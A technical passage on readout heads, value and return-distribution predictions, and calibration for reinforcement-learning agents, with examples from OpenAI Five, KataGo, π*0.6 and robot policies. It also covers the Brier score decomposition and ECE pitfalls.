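| B | 0.856 | 10% | 0.951 | 5 |
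| C | 0.492 | 10% | 0.547 | 60 |

A and C have almost the same mean, but their distributions clearly differ because A is quick and risky while C is slow and fairly safe. The distribution also shows when the delay varies. If half of C's successes took 10 steps and half took 110, its distribution would have humps at 0.90 and 0.33 as well as the 10% at zero.

Near-ties like this one can make a display of the distribution jump. If the robot can choose between a route through A and one through C, a tiny change in either estimate may switch its choice. The mean stays at about 0.49 while the chance of failure moves between 10% and 40%. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always takes the action with the highest mean, the means converge but the distributions may not. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, both converge. The jump would accurately reflect a changed plan, but a viewer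 who saw only the mean would miss it.

#### How coarse bins turn a late success into a failure

At γ = 0.95, a success from C has a return of only 0.046. The nearest values on C51's original bins are 0 and 0.4, so projection puts nearly nine tenths of the success probability on zero. Finer bins help, but every TD update projects again, and the blur builds up over the 60 steps from success back to C. The table shows how much probability would end up at zero if every step passed its projected distribution back exactly. The correct amount is 10%, the true chance of failure.

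| Bins | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 from −10 to 10 | 90% | 23% |
| 51 from 0 to 1 | 15% | 10% |

In the worst case, a state with a 90% chance of success appears to have a 90% chance of failure. Most of the other 10% is placed at 0.4, which looks like a success 18 steps away. Comparing the mean with actual average returns would not reveal the mistake, because projection keeps the mean at the correct 0.041.

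In the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) calls this blur diffusion error. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) describes a result showing that adding bins can make the error as small as desired. Even without extra bins, using bins that cover only the returns that can occur and a γ that keeps the returns for late successes well away from zero can reduce the error considerably. A quantile head avoids projection altogether. With 200 quantiles, an accurate head would place 20 at zero for C and 180 at the return for success.

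### A distribution over shaped return

Predicting the whole distribution of returns does not make an unreadable reward readable. With the bonus of 0.1 for each step of holding the cup and no discounting, A has a 40% chance of a return of 2.0 and a 60% chance of 3.0. B has a 10% chance of 0.5 and a 90% chance of 1.5, and C has a 10% chance of 6.0 and a 90% chance of 7.0. The worst outcome at C looks far better than the best outcome at B. The chance of a return above 1.75 is 100% at A and C and zero at B, which is not useful to a person waiting for the cup.

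Someone who knew the reward could work out that the humps are 1 apart because of the success reward, and recover the 60% and the 90%. This works only because every attempt from a given state lasts equally long in this example. If lengths varied, a success after 20 steps and a failure after 30 would both return 3.0, and even a more detailed distribution of returns couldn't separate them. A designer should therefore first choose a readable quantity, such as success, time or battery use, and then decide whether people need its whole distribution or just its mean.

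### Chance is not the same as ignorance

The predicted distribution describes how much the return varies because of chance in the environment and in the policy's choices, not how much the model has yet to learn. Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues both warn against taking a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unsure.

For example, a head trained on a million tosses of a fair coin should still predict 50% for each side. Its distribution is as wide as it can be, even though more tosses wouldn't improve the prediction. Now suppose a robot has carried a wine glass five times without dropping it. A head fitted to those attempts puts all its probability on success, but a robot that drops one glass in five would still have a 33% chance of five successes in a row. The distribution doesn't show that the evidence is this weak.

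Some of the spread may not come from chance. For a robot learning to grasp objects, Bellemare lists imprecise movements and the environment's behaviour as sources of spread, but also limited sensors, a changing policy and the network's approximations. The Atari games in the C51 tests were deterministic, yet the predicted distributions often resembled bell curves, which Bellemare and colleagues attribute to blurring caused by the bins.

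A designer could train several heads on different samples of the data to check whether there is enough data for a reliable prediction. If the heads predict a 10%, a 40% and a 75% chance of dropping the glass, there isn't enough. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prediction is reliable, since all the heads may make the same error.

### Steps and failures in π*0.6

*π*0.6* presents a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure and no discounting, so the return is −T for a success T steps away and −T minus the penalty for a failure T steps away.

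A separate value network receives the robot's observations and a written instruction, and outputs probabilities for 201 bins of possible return. Its training target at each moment is the return that actually followed, so training involves no bootstrapping. The method averages the bins, weighted by probability, into a single value and uses it to judge whether the robot's next 50 steps went better than expected. The policy learns from these judgments which actions did better than expected.

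The average sets an exchange rate between failures and steps. If the penalty is 133, the mean is about −73 at both A and C:

A: −20 − 0.4 × 133 = −73

C: −60 − 0.1 × 133 = −73

With a penalty of 100, A would have the higher value (−60 against −70). With a penalty of 200, C would (−80 against −100). The two states could be distinguished using the 201 bins, since A has 60% of its probability at −20 and 40% at −153, while C has 90% at −60 and 10% at −193. If the penalty is greater than the length of the longest attempt, every failure has a lower return than every success, and a display could show the chance of failure and the time remaining separately.

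The published curves show one value at each moment of an attempt, with rises in green and drops in red. They include a successful shirt-folding attempt, a failed attempt at another task, and examples from five further tasks. Physical Intelligence concludes that the values correctly identify mistakes and the speed of progress. The examples make this plausible, but they don't measure how often a drop came before a failure or how far off the predicted times were. The trained policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on some of the hardest jobs, which shows that the values are useful for training.

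Showing these curves to an operator would raise several complications. The values are scaled between −1 and 0 according to the longest episode of each task, so in a successful attempt −0.3 means 60 seconds to go if that episode lasts 200 seconds, and 180 seconds if it lasts 600. The training data combine human demonstrations with the robot's own attempts, so the prediction describes a mixture of policies. The observations are camera images and joint positions and include no clock, although most failures in box assembly happen because the robot runs out of time.

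### Value curves from a fleet of tea-making robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, packed shoes and prepared drinks, including Gongfu tea. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They plot quantiles of the predicted values over time for one successful and one failed tea-making attempt. The values tended to rise in the successful attempt, but in the failed one they fluctuated and stayed lower once the robot stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues call the curves "qualitative diagnostics", which is fair because they cover only two attempts.

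These quantiles describe the spread of scores across actions recorded in similar situations, not the spread of possible outcomes. The system's critic gives each action a single score. Suppose every recorded action led to success 60% of the time, with no discounting. A distribution over outcomes would have 40% at 0 and 60% at 1, whereas this one would be a single spike at 0.6. A low quantile therefore means that some recorded actions scored badly, and it isn't a bad-case forecast. The scores are also optimistic by design. During training on the robots, the critic's targets came from a high quantile of this distribution, up to the 90% level, so the scores estimate how well the robot will do if it goes on to pick one of the better recorded actions.

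Discounting also makes the predicted value harder to interpret. The long tasks typically took three to five minutes. With γ = 0.9999 and 30 steps per second, a certain success is worth 0.58 when it is three minutes away and about 0.41 when it is five minutes away. In the successful attempt, the most probable value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, which is roughly what the passing of time alone would produce if success had been certain from the start. In the failed attempt, it began higher, at about 0.5, and rose to 0.6 before levelling off, so an observer would have seen a modest improvement even though the attempt was going to fail.

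Wang and colleagues also use the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, as a signal of uncertainty, and they interpret its fall during training as growing confidence. Making the targets more cautious where entropy was high gave an average score of 0.88 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.84 for a constant level of caution. But entropy would also be low if the critic gave every recorded action the same wrong score, so an operator shouldn't take a narrow band on the screen as a sign that the predictions are correct.

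## Attaching readout heads to an agent, and whether they describe its decisions

Designers can attach a prediction head to an agent in several ways, whether it computes success probabilities, general value functions or return distributions. The connection determines what information the head can use and whether adding it changes the agent. Even accurate predictions may have little to do with why the agent acts as it does.

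### Four ways to connect a head

In many agents, a shared network turns the input, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called features. Small output layers then turn the features into an action and a value estimate. A readout head can be one more output layer on the same features.

Training adjusts each weight in a network using its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. When the head's error also trains the shared network, the gradients add up:

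total gradient = agent's gradient + w × head's gradient

The designer chooses w, the coefficient on the head's loss. Suppose the agent's gradient for one shared weight is 0.30 and the head's is −0.50. With w = 1, the total is −0.20, so the head reverses the direction of the change. With w = 0.01, the total is 0.295, so the head makes little difference. A stop-gradient keeps the head's gradient out of the shared network, leaving 0.30, while the head's own weights still update.

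A designer can also give the head its own network, or fit a decoder after the agent has finished training. A decoder is a small predictor that takes the agent's activations (the numbers inside its network as it runs) as input.

| Design | Extra cost | Changes the agent's training? | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that also trains the shared network | A small output layer, and a weight w to tune | Yes, for better or worse | Features that adapt to the head's question |
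| Head behind a stop-gradient | A small output layer | No | Whatever the agent's features retain |
| Separate network | A second full network and its training | No | Anything in its own input, but not the agent's memory |
| Decoder fitted afterwards | Recorded attempts and a short fit | No | Whatever the finished agent's activations retain |

In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021), agents played 49 Atari games while also predicting random features of the screen. In one version, only the gradients from these prediction heads trained the shared network, and the reward trained just the layers that chose actions and estimated value. These agents still outscored a standard agent whose whole network learned from reward. But another extra training task, an image-matching task called CURL, lowered scores in the long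 run.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a stop-gradient can make a head less accurate. An agent wandered at random around a square room with a reward in one cell by the top wall. The shared network learned only to predict how often the agent would soon bump into a wall, and a value head behind a stop-gradient estimated future reward from the network's features. Bumps are the same at all four walls, so the features didn't distinguish the side with the reward, and the value estimates were symmetrical. When the network instead learned to predict bumps after every possible sequence of up to three moves, the value head became as accurate as one that could train the whole network. Likewise, if the cup robot's features don't record how full the cup is, a head behind a stop-gradient can't use that information to predict spills, however long it trains.

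A separate network avoids this problem by learning its own features, as the value network in π\*0.6 does. A designer can also give it a sensor that the policy lacks. However, the network needs enough data to learn to interpret images, and it has no access to what the agent has stored in memory, such as how firmly the agent gripped the cup at the start.

Engineers fit a decoder to a finished agent, using complete attempts with known outcomes. Its input features therefore stay fixed, which is an advantage over a head that trains alongside the agent and has to keep adjusting as the features change. If engineers train the agent further, they have to refit the decoder.

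### OpenAI Five and its unreadable reward

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019, had a heavily shaped reward and several readout heads. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent makes around 20,000 decisions per hero in that time. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

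Berner and colleagues list 21 events that earned a reward or a penalty. Winning was worth 5 to each hero, while destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero also earned 6 for every 1,000 gold it collected, lost 1 for dying, and lost 0.15 for each second in the wrong part of the map. The training code then made three adjustments:

- It subtracted the enemy team's average reward.
- It multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so 1,000 gold was worth only 1.3 after half an hour.
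- It shared part of each hero's reward with the rest of the team.

Finally, it divided rewards by a running standard deviation. A spectator can't tell who is winning from the output of a critic trained on the resulting rewards. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that method's guarantees don't apply, so adding back a potential wouldn't recover the chance of winning.

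They also trained an agent without the shaping, rewarding it only for the final result. It learned to beat a scripted opponent, which surprised them, but it needed much more experience than the shaped agent. Even its critic would not have output a plain probability of winning, because the experiment used a discount horizon of one hour, which makes a certain win 45 minutes away worth about 0.47.

### Learning from 30-second segments

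Berner and colleagues added small networks to read the agent's predictions about the game from the output of its LSTM, the part of the agent that carries information from one step to the next. One predicted the probability of winning. Others predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within its team at the end of the game, and whether the hero would soon help to destroy each enemy building.

The win-probability head passed a gradient into the main network with a very small weight, for what the paper calls historical reasons. A stop-gradient blocked the gradients from the other heads. Berner and colleagues don't report a run without the win-probability head, so its effect on the agent is unknown, although the small weight suggests it was slight.

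A stop-gradient keeps a head from affecting the agent's training, but the head can still change behaviour if other software acts on its output. For example, a hand-written script used the wealth predictions to decide which heroes should buy items for the team.

OpenAI Five trained on segments of about 30 seconds, and most segments end long before anyone has won. The win-probability head therefore used the bootstrapping described earlier, one segment at a time. For a segment from time t₁ to t₂, every step gets the same label y:

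- y = 1 if the segment ends the game and the team wins
- y = 0 if the segment ends the game and the team loses
- y = ŷ(t₂) otherwise

Here ŷ(t₂) is the head's prediction at the end of the segment. If that prediction is 70%, all of the 225 or so steps in the segment get a label of 0.70. A 45-minute game has about 90 segments, so the final result passes back through about 90 predictions to reach the start of the game, compared with about 20,000 for one-step TD. Berner and colleagues say this trains the heads "to a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they give no figures.

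The building predictions use a discount with a two-minute horizon, so a hero that is certain to help destroy a tower in two minutes gets a prediction of about 37%. Berner and colleagues warn that these numbers are not calibrated probabilities. Each prediction also covers only whether one hero will help destroy the building, not whether it will fall. In the first game against OG, two heroes' predictions rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. Computer-controlled troops destroyed the tower half a minute later. The predictions of zero were correct, but a spectator who took them to mean that the tower was safe would have been wrong.

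### Three forecasts and a drafting tool

OpenAI (2018) had added the win-probability output in late June 2018 to inspect the agent. On 5 August, the agent played three public games against a strong human team, four of whose members had played professionally. The head gave a forecast before each game:

| Game | Forecast of an OpenAI Five win | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won | 21 min 37 s |
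| 2 | 76.2% | Won | 24 min 53 s |
| 3 | 2.9% | Lost | 35 min 47 s |

Before the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up of heroes for OpenAI Five. Its predicted chance of winning rose to 17% during the game, but it lost, as forecast.

The first forecast is the most striking, because human observers thought the line-ups were about even. The forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But three games are too few to show whether the 76.2% should have been 60% or 90%. The head had also learned from games between versions of the same agent, so its forecasts didn't account for how well these particular people played.

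In the first two games, the developers had also used the head to help choose the agent's heroes. Before a game, the teams take turns choosing, and the head's prediction on the first frame depends mostly on who has which heroes. Before the event, the developers had made up a first frame for each of 11 million possible match-ups. They had also written a program that searched the predictions for the best choice at each turn, assuming the opponents would also choose well. By 2019 the agent played 17 heroes, which allow 4,900,896 match-ups. When OG made its first choice in the final, the estimate of OpenAI Five's chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1%.

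The drafting program's preferences reflect how well the agent plays each hero as well as the hero's own strengths. The program gave a low value to the hero Earthshaker, which people rate more highly, because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's skills. Choosing the line-up with the highest estimate also tends to favour overestimates when there are many imperfect estimates, which may have inflated the first two forecasts.

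During drafting, the agent based each choice directly on the head's output. Once the game began, the agent used a different output layer to choose actions, and the win probability only described how the game was going. In the first game against OG, the probability dropped about five minutes in, when the agent unexpectedly lost three heroes. It reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after the agent's team had killed three of the opponents.

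OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. As Rerun trained, its predictions for a replay of the same game came to resemble the original curve. This suggests that the curve reflected the state of the game rather than a quirk of one network.

### Did the agent have plans?

Raiman and colleagues used similar heads to look for plans. In Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, decoders take the LSTM's hidden state, which is its memory of the game so far, and predict events such as a hero reaching a place, attacking a building or dying. The label for an event is:

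yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. An event 30 seconds away gives a label of 0.78, and one 90 seconds away gives 0.47. Because the formula takes the maximum rather than the sum, only the nearest event counts. At the end of a segment, the decoder's own prediction stands in for the unseen future, so these decoders could learn while the agent was still training.

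Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself, using a threshold to turn each output into a yes or no. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictions also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the other game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower until an enemy hero arrived to defend it. The decoders also made mistakes, such as predicting the death of a hero that narrowly escaped.

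These results show that the hidden state contains information about what the team will do, but not that it contains a plan. An experienced spectator can often predict an attack from the heroes' positions and the condition of the towers, and the hidden state records much of the same information. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions improved throughout training. OpenAI Five was not planning the enemy's attacks, so accurate predictions of this kind can come from an understanding of the situation rather than a plan.

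Raiman and colleagues do not report two further tests that would help. One is to train a decoder on the current observations alone and check whether the hidden state adds anything. The other is to alter the hidden state so that the decoder predicts an attack on a different tower, then see whether the heroes go there. The decoders could still help a human teammate, who needs an accurate forecast of where the heroes will go next more than an explanation of why they go there.

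### KataGo: heads that improve the agent

OpenAI kept its heads from affecting training much, but other designers add heads to improve training. In Go, two players place stones on a board that usually has 361 points, and the player who controls more of it at the end wins. KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself, has a head that predicts the winner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added an ownership head, which predicts who will control each point at the end, and a score head, which predicts the final margin. Both heads' errors also train the shared network.

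Wu's explanation is that a game has many parts but only one result. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that its evaluation was wrong somewhere, and the network needs many such games to learn where. The ownership labels show that it misjudged only that corner, so training can correct that error directly. Wu suggests that the same approach should help whenever an outcome is made up of smaller events. The cup robot's success, for instance, depends on a firm grip, a clear route and a gentle landing.

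To measure the benefit, Wu removed one component at a time and trained for about two days. The full program reached a rating of 1329 Elo. Without the ownership and score heads, it reached 1139, a gap of 190 points, at which the full program would be expected to win about 75% of games between the two. The version without these heads needed 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach 1139, the largest effect of the six components tested. Removing the head that predicts the opponent's next move lowered the rating to 1255. The runs were short, and Wu calls the speed-up factors approximate. Wu also removed the ownership and score heads together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

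Wu mostly guessed the weights for these heads, aiming for extra gradients roughly 10 to 40% as large as those from the main heads, so that they would affect training without dominating it. A designer who adds a shared head for readability also has to choose a weight and check that the agent still performs well.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says that players like to analyse games with KataGo partly because its extra heads estimate score and ownership. A player can see which areas KataGo predicts it will win, in terms every Go player already uses. Players can also check the two predictions against each other. The ownership head outputs a number from −1 to 1 for each point, and the sum over the board, adjusted for the second player's bonus, should roughly match the predicted margin unless at least one of the heads is wrong.

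The score head directly influences KataGo's moves. Wu's search rewards winning and, to a lesser extent, a better margin, and it gets the expected margin from that head. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo does not use the ownership output in play. Training on ownership affects moves only indirectly, by shaping the features that the rest of the program uses.

### When an accurate head misses the reason

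If the predicted chance of success falls just before the cup robot slows down, that doesn't by itself show that the robot slowed down because of the risk. Suppose the features record both a loose grip and a wet floor. The head lowers its prediction for either one, but the layer that chooses actions responds only to the grip. On a wet floor, if the grip is firm, the displayed prediction correctly falls to 60% while the robot keeps driving at full speed.

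An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. To test for this, an engineer could change only the wet-floor feature. The head's output would change but the action would not, which would show that the policy does not use that feature.

A head can be closely connected to the agent and still use information that the policy ignores. Training the shared network on the head's errors may add information about the wet floor that only the head uses. A stop-gradient head or a decoder shows that the network still contains the information after the agent's own training, but not that the policy relies on it. A separate network shows neither, because it can detect the wet floor from its own camera input. All of these designs can produce accurate warnings, so the choice may not matter to a person who only needs to know when to step in.

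### What frozen robot policies retain

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* fitted linear decoders (weighted sums of a model's features) to predict a discounted success value from the features of vision-language-action models. These models learn to imitate recorded robot movements and are not trained to predict success. The data for the decoders came from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer.

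The table shows their R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Input to the decoder | R² on new attempts at familiar tasks | R² on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image network | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image and text network | 0.67 | 0.51 |
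| An untrained random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's own joint and position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Which task it is | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows check whether a decoder could do well just by detecting how much time had passed or by recognising an easy task. Neither piece of information predicts much here. A stricter test compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose success values differed by at least 0.20. The main decoder for Pi0.5 gave the higher score to the better moment in 94% of 4,605 pairs, and ten runs with different settings averaged 92%. With the labels shuffled, the figure was 50%, as expected from guessing.

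The decoders clearly find information about success, but it is less clear whether that information reflects anything the policies learned from controlling robots. DINOv2 and CLIP have never controlled a robot and do almost as well, so much of the information must be visible in the scene, where any good image network can extract it. The paired test covered only Pi0.5, so it doesn't show whether the policy has an advantage over the image networks on that test.

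#### Using the decoder to choose actions

The study then tested whether the decoder could improve behaviour. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 short movements, and a simulator tried out the first five actions of each. The program chose among the results with the help of the decoder's score:

| Task | Usual choice | Random choice among 16 | Choice using the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
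| Put a bottle in a wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The success rate rose substantially on two tasks and hardly at all on the third. Plate-pushing attempts took 482 seconds instead of the usual 22.

The study concludes that the policy "does not fully exploit" the signal in its features. If so, the head would be accurate about something the policy doesn't use. But the program also used the simulator in two ways that random choice did not. It first took any movement that completed the task in the simulator, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the decoder's score. The simulator may therefore account for part of the gain, and a version with the simulator but without the decoder would show how much. The decoder also scored images from after each movement, which the policy doesn't have when it chooses, so the gain may partly reflect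 information the policy lacked rather than information it failed to use.

#### Changing the instruction

Another test kept the images the same and changed the written instruction. If the robot is halfway through pushing a plate and the instruction now asks for an open drawer, the predicted success should usually fall. With one decoder, the original instruction got the higher score in only 54% of pairs, and with two others in 45% and 37%. The results varied widely between tasks, with 91% for the wine rack and 16% for the middle drawer. The decoder responds to the instruction, but not reliably in the right direction, so an operator who switched the robot to a new task could see the predicted success rise when it should fall.

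Decoders can also fail completely on new tasks. On RobotWin, a second set of simulated tasks, the Pi0.5 vision features gave an R² of 0.87 for familiar tasks and −0.85 for unfamiliar ones, which is much worse than guessing the average. Fitting a decoder takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor, but before refitting it for a new task, someone has to collect successes and failures on that task.

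### Making the agent decide by its readable predictions

A designer can also remove the gap between the readout and the decision by making the agent choose its actions from the readable predictions. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, point out that GVFs can't soundly explain a preference if the agent may not be using them. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model computes every action value in two stages:

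Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F(s, a) is a list of GVFs for quantities a person has chosen, and C is a network that combines them into one action value. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so anything that affects its choice must do so through the GVFs. Lin and colleagues call the GVFs self-predictions because they predict what will happen under the policy they help determine.

The two stages train separately. TD updates train the GVFs to predict the chosen quantities, and the reward trains only C. If the reward also trained the GVFs, it could gradually turn an output labelled "chance of a spill" into some other number that helped C.

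#### Explaining a preference

Suppose the cup robot is choosing between a left and a right route. Suppose also that C takes the chance of success, then subtracts 0.5 times the chance of a spill and 0.01 for each percentage point of battery used.

| Prediction | Left route | Right route | Contribution to preferring left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 60% | +0.30 |
| Chance of a spill | 30% | 10% | −0.10 |
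| Battery used | 12% | 8% | −0.04 |
| Action value | 0.63 | 0.47 | +0.16 |

The robot goes left because it is more likely to succeed that way, despite a higher risk of spilling and higher battery use. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two action values.

When C is a neural network, a prediction has no fixed weight, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages C's slope with respect to each prediction along a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's. Multiplying each average slope by the difference in that prediction again gives contributions that add up to the whole preference. To keep explanations short, they show the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. In the cup example, the chance of success is enough, because its contribution of 0.30 is larger than the negative total of 0.14.

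#### What it found and what it costs

In two standard tests, landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, ESP agents eventually performed as well as ordinary agents. The third test was a strategy game in which players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes. An ESP agent with 17 predictions won nearly every game against the opponent it trained on. An ordinary agent with the same narrow 17-number layer, but no training to give those numbers a meaning, never learned to play. The ESP agents' predictions came close to what happened when Lin and colleagues simulated the rest of the game.

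The explanations exposed some flaws. When the cart was near the right-hand end of its track, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation at the left-hand end, it pushed left again, towards the edge. The explanation showed that the agent gave too much weight to the pole's angle and too little to the boundary.

In the strategy game, an ESP agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent that attacked along the bottom lane. The agent could afford a defence but bought only one building there. It predicted that a stronger defence would work, but gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation correctly showed what had produced the agent's bad decision.

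The main drawback is that someone has to choose quantities that cover everything that matters for the reward. If they leave out spills, the agent may be unable to avoid them, whereas leaving spills out of an ordinary readout head doesn't harm the policy. Using the reward itself as the only quantity would always be sufficient, but the critic would be unreadable again. A long list also causes problems, as the strategy-game agent learned less steadily with 131 predictions than with 17.

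Lin and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy when it stores values in tables, the chosen quantities are expressive enough and the target values stay fixed for long enough between updates. The neural networks in their tests don't meet these conditions. The explanations are also limited. They can show that the robot chose the left route because it predicted a 90% chance of success there, but the network that produced this prediction is as hard to interpret as any other.

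## What calibration means for a value prediction, and how it fails

A success-probability head is calibrated if attempts succeed 60% of the time when it outputs 60%, 90% of the time when it outputs 90%, and so on for every number it produces. Testing this takes many attempts, because a single attempt either succeeds or fails and can't show whether a prediction of 60% was right.

A calibrated head can still be useless. Suppose half of the robot's attempts start with a firm grip and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half start with a loose grip and succeed 10% of the time. A head that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to step in. A head that outputs 90% for a firm grip and 10% for a loose one is just as well calibrated, and it shows which attempts need watching. Only the second head has resolution, which means that its predictions separate situations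 that turn out differently. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) gives a real example of a well-calibrated model without resolution, which predicts the league's historical home win rate for every home team throughout the game.

### Scoring a table of forecasts

Suppose a head makes one forecast at the start of each of 100 attempts:

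| Forecast | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the 60% forecasts lie on the diagonal, the 90% forecasts below it and the 10% forecasts above it, so the head is overconfident at both ends.

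Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of attempts:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

The typical forecast is therefore off by 6 percentage points. But a head that output 60% for every attempt would have an ECE of zero, so choosing heads by ECE alone would favour that head even though it is useless for telling attempts apart.

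The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the table it is 0.198. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives its standard decomposition into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (forecast − success rate)². Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Here it is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.006.
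- Resolution is the average of (success rate − overall success rate)². The overall rate is 60%, so this is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.048.
- Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends on the task and not on the head.

The parts add up to 0.006 − 0.048 + 0.24 = 0.198. A constant forecast of 60% has no reliability error and no resolution, so it scores 0.24, which is worse than the overconfident head's 0.198. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a useful forecast needs more resolution than reliability error.

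### How bins distort the result

That table was easy to score because the head output only three different values. Most heads output values like 0.6137 and rarely repeat one, so engineers sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and compare each bin's average forecast with its success rate. The choice of bins can change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows three very different diagrams of the same season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, plotted with 9, 10 and 11 bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), one language model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

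*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can also hide errors. If attempts forecast at 62% succeed 68% of the time, and equally many attempts forecast at 68% succeed 62% of the time, a bin containing both groups has an average forecast that exactly matches its success rate.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They contain fewer attempts, so random variation can look like calibration error. With ten attempts in a bin, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 60% will differ from the observed success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 attempts, the average gap is about 1.2 points. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that ECE therefore falls as the test set grows, even if calibration stays the same. A robot tested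 5,000 times may look better calibrated than one tested 200 times simply because it was tested more.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to set the bins from the data, assuming only that a higher forecast should not go with a lower success rate. The method sorts the forecasts and merges neighbours wherever the success rate falls. Suppose there are equal numbers of forecasts at 50%, 60% and 70%, with success rates of 40%, 70% and 60% respectively. The success rate falls between the last two groups, so they merge and both get a corrected value of 65%.

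The corrected forecasts also give a decomposition whose parts always add up to the original forecasts' score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that with ordinary bins, the three parts add up exactly for the binned forecasts but generally not for the original ones. In the cup table, replacing each forecast with its success rate lowers the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.192. The drop of 0.006 is the miscalibration, and the gap of 0.048 between 0.192 and the constant forecast's 0.24 is the resolution. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can dependably estimate true calibration error without some assumption.

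### Quantities, intervals and whole distributions

The same idea applies to predictions of battery use. Trips predicted to use 12% should use 12% on average. This check needs to group trips by their predicted use. Suppose a head predicts 10% for short trips that use 8%, and 14% for equally many long trips that use 16%. The average prediction and the average use are both 12%, so comparing them across all trips would miss both errors.

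A prediction also has to be compared with the quantity it is defined to predict. The motor-temperature prediction with an 8-second time scale predicts a weighted average of all later readings, so it should be compared with that average, not with the single reading 8 seconds later. About 37 seconds of later readings are needed to cover 99% of the weight.

The usual check for a range is coverage. If a head outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles of battery use, nine trips in ten should fall between them, with one in twenty below and one in twenty above. If 10% of trips fall above the range and none below, the coverage is right, but robots that set out with only the upper limit's charge would run out twice as often as they should. A range from 0 to 100% always covers the result, so ranges should also be judged on width, just as probabilities are judged on resolution.

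An engineer can check whole predicted distributions by calculating, for each trip, what share of the distribution lies below the actual result. Over many trips, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, trips use more battery than predicted. If they bunch at both ends, the predicted distributions are too narrow.

### One hundred episodes hold one hundred outcomes

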